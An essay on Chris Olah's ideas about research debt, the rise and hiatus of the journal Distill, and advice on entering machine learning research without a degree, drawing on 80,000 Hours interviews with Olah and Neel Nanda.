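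He calls this research debt, after technical debt, which programmers build up when they write messy code to finish quickly. In an extreme case, it can stop a field. Olah retells a story from the mathematician William Thurston, who proved so many results so fast, and explained so few of them, that others had trouble following. Newcomers couldn't build on results they didn't understand, and they would get no credit for proving them again.

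Research debt gets worse as a field grows. If each of n researchers explains their own work once and reads everyone else's explanations, there are n explanations and n(n − 1) readings. Growing from 10 researchers to 100 therefore raises the number of explanations from 10 to 100 and the number of readings from 90 to 9,900.

Suppose each person in a field writes one explanation and reads everyone else's. Each explanation takes 10 hours to write and 2 hours to read, but spending 20 hours on it would cut the reading time to 1 hour. With ten people, the extra effort raises the total from 280 hours to 290. With a hundred, it cuts the total from 20,800 hours to 11,900. Better writing also lets a field grow larger before it splits. If each person can spare 200 hours a year for this, the field can have 96 members with the quick explanations and 181 with the careful ones. Real researchers don't read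 everything in their field, but Olah would say that fields split this way, because people specialise when they can't keep up.

The gain is largest when one author has a huge audience. Olah's most-read piece is a tutorial on LSTMs, a kind of neural network with a memory that researchers used widely for language. He said people had read it several million times. If 3 million readers had each saved one second, they would have saved about 830 hours in total. Most of his blog posts took 50 to 200 hours to write, so even a long revision that saved each reader a second could save more time than it took. The best explanation available also attracts more readers, so a modest improvement can sometimes multiply an article's value.

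The term research debt caught on among people working on AI safety. The AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, for example, quotes the essay's comparison with technical debt. Language models now also give readers a way to reduce the work of understanding research, and Neel Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that anyone trying to enter a field without using them was making a mistake. A model can explain a badly written paper to each reader separately, but it helps less with ideas that the researchers themselves haven't finished digesting.

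### What authors forget about their readers

Olah thinks a good explanation needs a clear way of thinking about the topic and good execution. He has little advice on the first, except that he stays annoyed with his own understanding until it feels nice. On execution, he says experts often put great effort into an explanation that nobody else can follow. When told it is confusing, they revise it until it is even worse, though it seems perfectly clear to them throughout.

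His theory is that authors have room in working memory and motivation that their readers lack. People can hold only a small amount of information in working memory at once. Authors have already memorised the terms and ideas, while readers have to keep track of them. When someone complains of confusion, the author adds detail, which gives the reader even more to keep track of. Authors are also motivated because they know why the idea matters and have already got through the hard parts, but readers don't yet know whether the effort will be worth it.

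Olah wants authors to reduce the strain on readers' memory without dumbing the idea down, which would leave the important part unexplained. Diagrams help because readers can see how the parts fit together without holding them all in mind. Authors can annotate equations, put reminders in the margin, and arrange the text so that a paragraph rarely depends on something many pages back. They can also ask whether they need each new term. The natural way to motivate readers is to tell them what an idea will let them do before asking them to work through it.

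This is only Olah's theory, and he stresses that he isn't a psychologist, but it explains why experts can't find the fault by rereading their own work. They would learn more by watching a newcomer read it.

### Distill

In 2017, Olah helped to found Distill, a journal of explanations and interactive articles about machine learning, to try to reduce research debt. Good explanations often appeared as blog posts, which did little for their writers' academic careers. Olah hoped that if a journal published such work, universities would reward it like any other paper and more people would do it.

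By 2021 he had given up two of the assumptions behind this plan. He no longer thought lack of reward was the main obstacle. The work is hard, and the people who do it mostly feel driven to. If a tutorial counts as much as an ordinary paper but takes five times the effort, career incentives still favour the paper. He also no longer thought a journal's approval made much difference. Flexible institutions judged unusual work on its merits wherever it appeared, traditional ones found Distill too weird, and few were in between.

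Distill did well by other measures. In its first-year review, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. Its articles also showed that explaining can be part of research. Gabriel Goh found gaps in his own thinking while building interactive diagrams for his article on momentum, a way of speeding up training. One contributor, in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), described deleting everything and starting again a couple of times, but thought writing for Distill makes people better researchers. Olah was also proud of an experiment in which people spent months writing published responses to a controversial paper, in place of ordinary peer review.

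But the journal had published only 12 papers by the time of that review, and its volunteer editors were spending 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article. This supports Olah's view that effort was the main obstacle, though not conclusively, because Distill had too few editors to publish many more articles even if the rewards had attracted more authors.

Some people also thought it corrupt that Distill's editors published in their own journal. Olah was open to this charge because *Zoom In* and much of his other work on circuits appeared there. He said that very few people made interactive papers, and most of them helped run Distill or knew someone who did. The editors sometimes held back their own articles to avoid appearing to favour themselves, even when they thought the articles would benefit readers.

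When Wiblin asked whether Distill would shut down, Olah talked about its benefits and its large costs but didn't announce a closure. On 2 July 2021, before the interview came out, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus "which may be extended indefinitely". The editors were burnt out. They had been trying to mentor authors whom they might later have to reject, and they could not keep up their own standard of editing. They now thought that most authors would do better to publish articles like Distill's on their own websites, with feedback from colleagues, and they left the journal's template free for anyone to use. The list of issues in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* still ends in 2021.

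## Getting into research without a degree

Distill tried to win academic credit for unusual work. Olah had already become a researcher without academic credentials, and he spent much of episode #108 discussing how he did it and who else should try.

Olah took time off from university to support an acquaintance from a Toronto community workshop whom police had mistaken for a bomb-maker. A court later cleared the acquaintance of every charge. During long lulls in the case, Olah designed 3D printers and, with a friend, wrote free software for designing objects to print. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to pursue ambitious projects instead of studying. He told 80,000 Hours that choosing between going back to university and spending two years on whatever he liked "wasn't a difficult decision".

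Olah thinks the fellowship's approval was worth more to him than the money. The adults in his life had not supported his plans before, but they did once a third party backed him. He also presented the plan as reversible, since he could still return to university after the two years.

After about a year, Olah switched from 3D printers to machine learning, for several reasons. His main collaborator dropped out. Over dinner with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Olah explained how free printing tools might help end scarcity. Karnofsky thought the project would teach Olah useful skills but didn't think it was valuable. Olah was miffed, and took a few years to see the criticism as helpful. Michael Nielsen, whom Olah knew in Toronto, was also writing a textbook on neural networks and running seminars to practise the material, just as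 the field was taking off.

Nielsen treated Olah more or less as a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah then began writing to research groups asking to visit. When Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advertised for PhD students, Olah spent about a week on an email asking to be considered. He got a place but didn't take it. He also gave talks about his results, which he calls "very modestly interesting". After one at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship that lasted two years.

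Google Brain had about 30 people at the time. Olah helped with various projects, including DeepDream, but mostly tried to find out what happened inside neural networks, which very few others were doing. Once he had a clear idea of the research group he wanted to build, he and his managers agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. He moved to OpenAI to start a team called Clarity, and then to Anthropic.

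The people who helped Olah most could judge him directly, without relying on a degree. Nielsen taught him, Bengio had an email from him, and Dean knew his work from the talk. But Olah needed time to produce something worth judging, and the fellowship paid for that time.

### Who should skip university

Olah thinks almost everyone who emails him to ask whether to go to university should go. People who do something else have to work hard for long periods with nobody making them, and he thinks many can't. His test is whether they have already done a large project, in software or science for example, purely because they wanted to. They also need enough money to live on.

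He bases this test on the Thiel Fellows he saw thrive, many of whom had already done such a project. Some of the others had finished an undergraduate degree before they turned 20, so they aren't examples of succeeding without one. The test seems sensible, but Olah saw only people the fellowship had already selected and funded. He couldn't see what happened to people with equally good projects who left university without its $100,000.

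Wiblin asked whether this path was only for really talented people. Olah guessed that self-motivation matters more than anything else, but he didn't feel qualified to advise people very different from himself.

Taking a year off is much less risky than dropping out. Neel Nanda, who told 80,000 Hours about his career in 2025, took a gap year after his undergraduate degree and did three internships in AI safety. He didn't enjoy any of them much, but he became convinced that there was useful work he could do. If the year had gone badly, he could have tried something else, and he had a job offer from a trading firm when he made the choice.

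### PhDs and research groups

People also ask Olah whether they should do a PhD or join a company. He tells them to compare the particular groups they could join by how much they would learn from the people there and how good the research environment is. Either can be the better choice, depending on the group.

Nanda gives similar but more detailed advice on comparing groups. Managing people and doing research are different skills, and he thinks the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they have no time for their students. He suggests asking a supervisor's students, somewhere they can speak honestly, how much time they get and what they would change. He calls it "a trap" when the supervisor has a great reputation but the students are unhappy.

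Nanda sees a PhD as a place to learn and thinks students should feel free to leave when something better comes along. He persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team, though he admits he is biased about whether this was right. In an earlier 80,000 Hours episode, Daniel Ziegler described leaving a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spending six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview, and getting the job. The best argument for staying is that PhD students often have more freedom than company researchers to develop their own research agenda, and Nanda thinks the field needs more people who can do that.

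All of these people had a first degree, so their careers are weak evidence that a researcher can skip university, though they are decent evidence that one can skip or abandon a PhD.

### Combining skills

Olah says the most useful lesson from his own career is to look for a valuable combination of skills. Many of his early contributions were illustrations that explained complicated ideas in machine learning. He wasn't exceptional at drawing or at machine learning, but he thinks that for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining the two.

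He describes this with a term from economics, the Pareto frontier. Someone is on the frontier if nobody else is at least as good at every skill and better at one or more. Suppose three people's scores out of 10 for machine learning and drawing are (9, 2), (2, 9) and (6, 6). All three are on the frontier. The third person is second best at each skill, but neither of the others matches them at both. If a project needs at least 5 in each skill, only the third person can do it.

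Olah thinks there is less competition for unusual combinations of skills because society already trains many people in the standard skills. Fifty skills make 1,225 pairs, though most pairs aren't much use. Wiblin brought up philosophers of economics, who complain that neither philosophers nor economists accept them. Olah answered that his illustrations were a contribution to machine learning, for machine learning researchers, and weren't interdisciplinary in that sense. He just happened to need drawing to make them. This suggests choosing a second skill that helps with something people in an existing field already want.

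Olah particularly recommends combining technical knowledge with people management, communication or web development. Scientists can use web development to build interactive charts of their data, but this combination is probably less rare than it was in 2021. By 2025 Nanda was recommending AI agents for writing programs that nobody will need to build on later, which include many such charts.

### Writing to strangers

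Olah says that 99% of the cold emails he gets are terrible. Some people want him to do their homework or answer a question they could have looked up in a minute. Even a polite, well-written email is unlikely to get a reply if the writer only says they want to get into machine learning and would like a half-hour call.

A better email might come from someone who has read *Zoom In*, tried its rotation test on a small network of their own, and found that one apparent curve detector also fires on straight lines. They could explain this in two sentences and ask whether the researcher would still call it a curve detector. The researcher can answer quickly and tell that the writer understands the work.

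Many of Olah's most successful emails were less than a page long, but he had read five of the recipient's papers first. He spent a week on some of his most important emails. He suggests choosing a recipient the sender would be really excited to work with, ideally someone a bit less famous.

Nanda also tells people to avoid emailing the most prominent researchers. He suggests the first author of a paper, or somebody who joined his team in the last six months, because they are more likely to have time. He puts more emphasis than Olah on making an email quick to answer, and there's a decent chance he will reply if he can do it within a minute. The reader may stop at any point, so the request and the most impressive facts about the writer should come early, with a link to a separate document for the details.

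A week is a long time to spend on one email. If a generic email takes ten minutes and has a 1 in 500 chance of getting a useful reply, someone who sends 240 of them in a 40-hour week has about a 38% chance of getting at least one. A single email that takes the whole week would need the same 38% chance to do as well. Judging by these invented numbers, Olah's approach makes sense mainly when a reply could lead to a job or a mentor. The writer also learns something from the papers, even if nobody answers.

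In 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a collection of career advice from past guests, Michelle Hutchinson describes a quicker approach. She needed comments on a grant application about virtue ethics, a branch of philosophy she knew little about, so she wrote to a few of the world's leading specialists. She thinks two out of three replied and were willing to read the application. But Hutchinson was working at a research institute, and the specialists would probably have been less inclined to help someone with no affiliation.

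### Visas and friendships

Olah considers immigration an underrated problem for people without degrees. He says almost all US visas require an undergraduate degree. His own visa, for an "alien of extraordinary ability", didn't require one, but that is little help to someone who hasn't yet had the chance to do anything extraordinary. During his fellowship he had no visa to live in the United States, so he stayed in Canada and only visited the San Francisco Bay Area. He made some friends through the fellowship, but thinks it might have helped him more socially if he could have lived there.

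University also makes it much easier for young people to find friends and romantic partners. Olah says missing this was a really significant loss, which he didn't understand at the time. At Google, several of his colleagues had children his age. When he tried to make friends with PhD students, some assumed he had a doctorate, called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his intern.

Olah often finds social events stressful. To motivate himself, he invented the micromarriage, a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the person he will marry. A party with a 1 in 1,000 chance is worth 1,000 micromarriages, so he can count it as progress even if he meets nobody. He agreed with Wiblin that the same trick could work for finding an outstanding job. It would suit cold emails, since even a good one can easily fail.

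### Whether the route is still open

Machine learning was a small field when Olah entered it, and he says its rapid growth made it easier to get in. Nanda credits his success mostly to luck, including good timing. He was about the fourth person to join Anthropic's interpretability team, which had more than 25 people by 2025. Someone who joins a fast-growing field early can soon be one of its most experienced members without being unusually good. Newcomers can no longer do that in mechanistic interpretability, though they might in a field that is tiny now.

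Podcasts mostly interview people whose unusual choices worked out. Karnofsky, in the same collection of advice, defends people who go to school and get a job because it would be weird not to, and who turn away cults. He thinks they often end up better off. Nanda adds that people tend to believe they need more of what they already do too much of. A student who can't stand deadlines may therefore be especially drawn to Olah's story, even though Olah would advise that student to stay at university.

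How much a degree matters also depends on the field. Nobody can practise law without credentials, and Olah would be nervous about a doctor without a medical degree, but machine learning was far more flexible. He knew of several other researchers at the top labs who had no PhD, such as Alec Radford of OpenAI, and one university encouraged Olah to apply for a professorship.

According to Nanda, by 2025 AI companies mainly wanted research ability, preferably proven, and engineering skill. He calls a paper "a portable credential" because good work counts wherever the author did it. A PhD from a prestigious lab still makes people more likely to look at an applicant's work properly. The hardest skill to learn alone may be engineering in a huge codebase that hundreds of other people are changing. People mostly learn this by working at a technology company.

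Newcomers can also apply for the sort of mentoring Olah got through knowing Nielsen. When people ask Nanda to mentor them, he sends them to MATS, a programme in which he and other researchers supervise people new to AI safety research. He takes on eight people about every six months, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. They write the code, and he helps them decide what to try next. For people without a mentor, he suggests unambitious projects, such as small improvements to existing papers, which they can abandon if the idea doesn't work.

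Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, and that seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies. Several more had important jobs in government or regulation, and some of the rest may not have wanted a job at an AI company. But Nanda tries to choose people who can already work fairly independently, so the average applicant's chances are presumably worse than theirs.

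Nanda's advice on credentials is mostly about PhDs, and he has an undergraduate degree himself. A good enough paper might persuade a research team to ignore an applicant's lack of a degree, but the applicant may still need a visa.

### Did the interviews bring people in?

80,000 Hours reused parts of episode #108 in its 2025 collection of 22 clips from 16 guests. Three of the clips are Olah's, on combining skills, writing cold emails, and developing taste and technique. Only Karnofsky and Benjamin Todd have as many. The editors didn't include his advice on whether to go to university, and the advice they chose is just as useful to people with degrees.

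Public accounts from people who changed course because of either interview are much harder to find. In *Why I've been paying attention to interpretability*, Sharda describes first learning about mechanistic interpretability from episode #107, around November 2024. Sharda had recently seen a language model produce good analogies that weren't in the medical literature it was working from, and was already wondering what was happening inside the model. Over the next few days, Sharda read the Distill articles on circuits and everything else by Olah that turned up. No researcher seems to have publicly credited episode #108 with getting them into the field.

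Researchers credit Olah for other things. Evan Hubinger had already written up Olah's ideas about safety in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), two years before the podcast. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) that he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and he gave Olah a lot of the credit for championing it in the meantime.

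Eric Chu's *Stacked non-linearities* (2022) lists Olah and Nanda among people who do research without a PhD. Chu had wanted to make a podcast about unusual careers in AI, partly inspired by 80,000 Hours, but thought it was less needed as the ways into the field became more varied. The post doesn't mention either of Olah's interviews.

Interpretability has grown a lot since 2021, but so has interest in AI generally, and programmes such as MATS now help newcomers enter the field, so many of the new researchers would probably have come anyway. Nanda credits a careers call with 80,000 Hours, which annoyed him at the time because the adviser kept telling him to work on AI safety. The call put him in touch with researchers whose work made sense to him, and after his year of internships Olah offered him a job.
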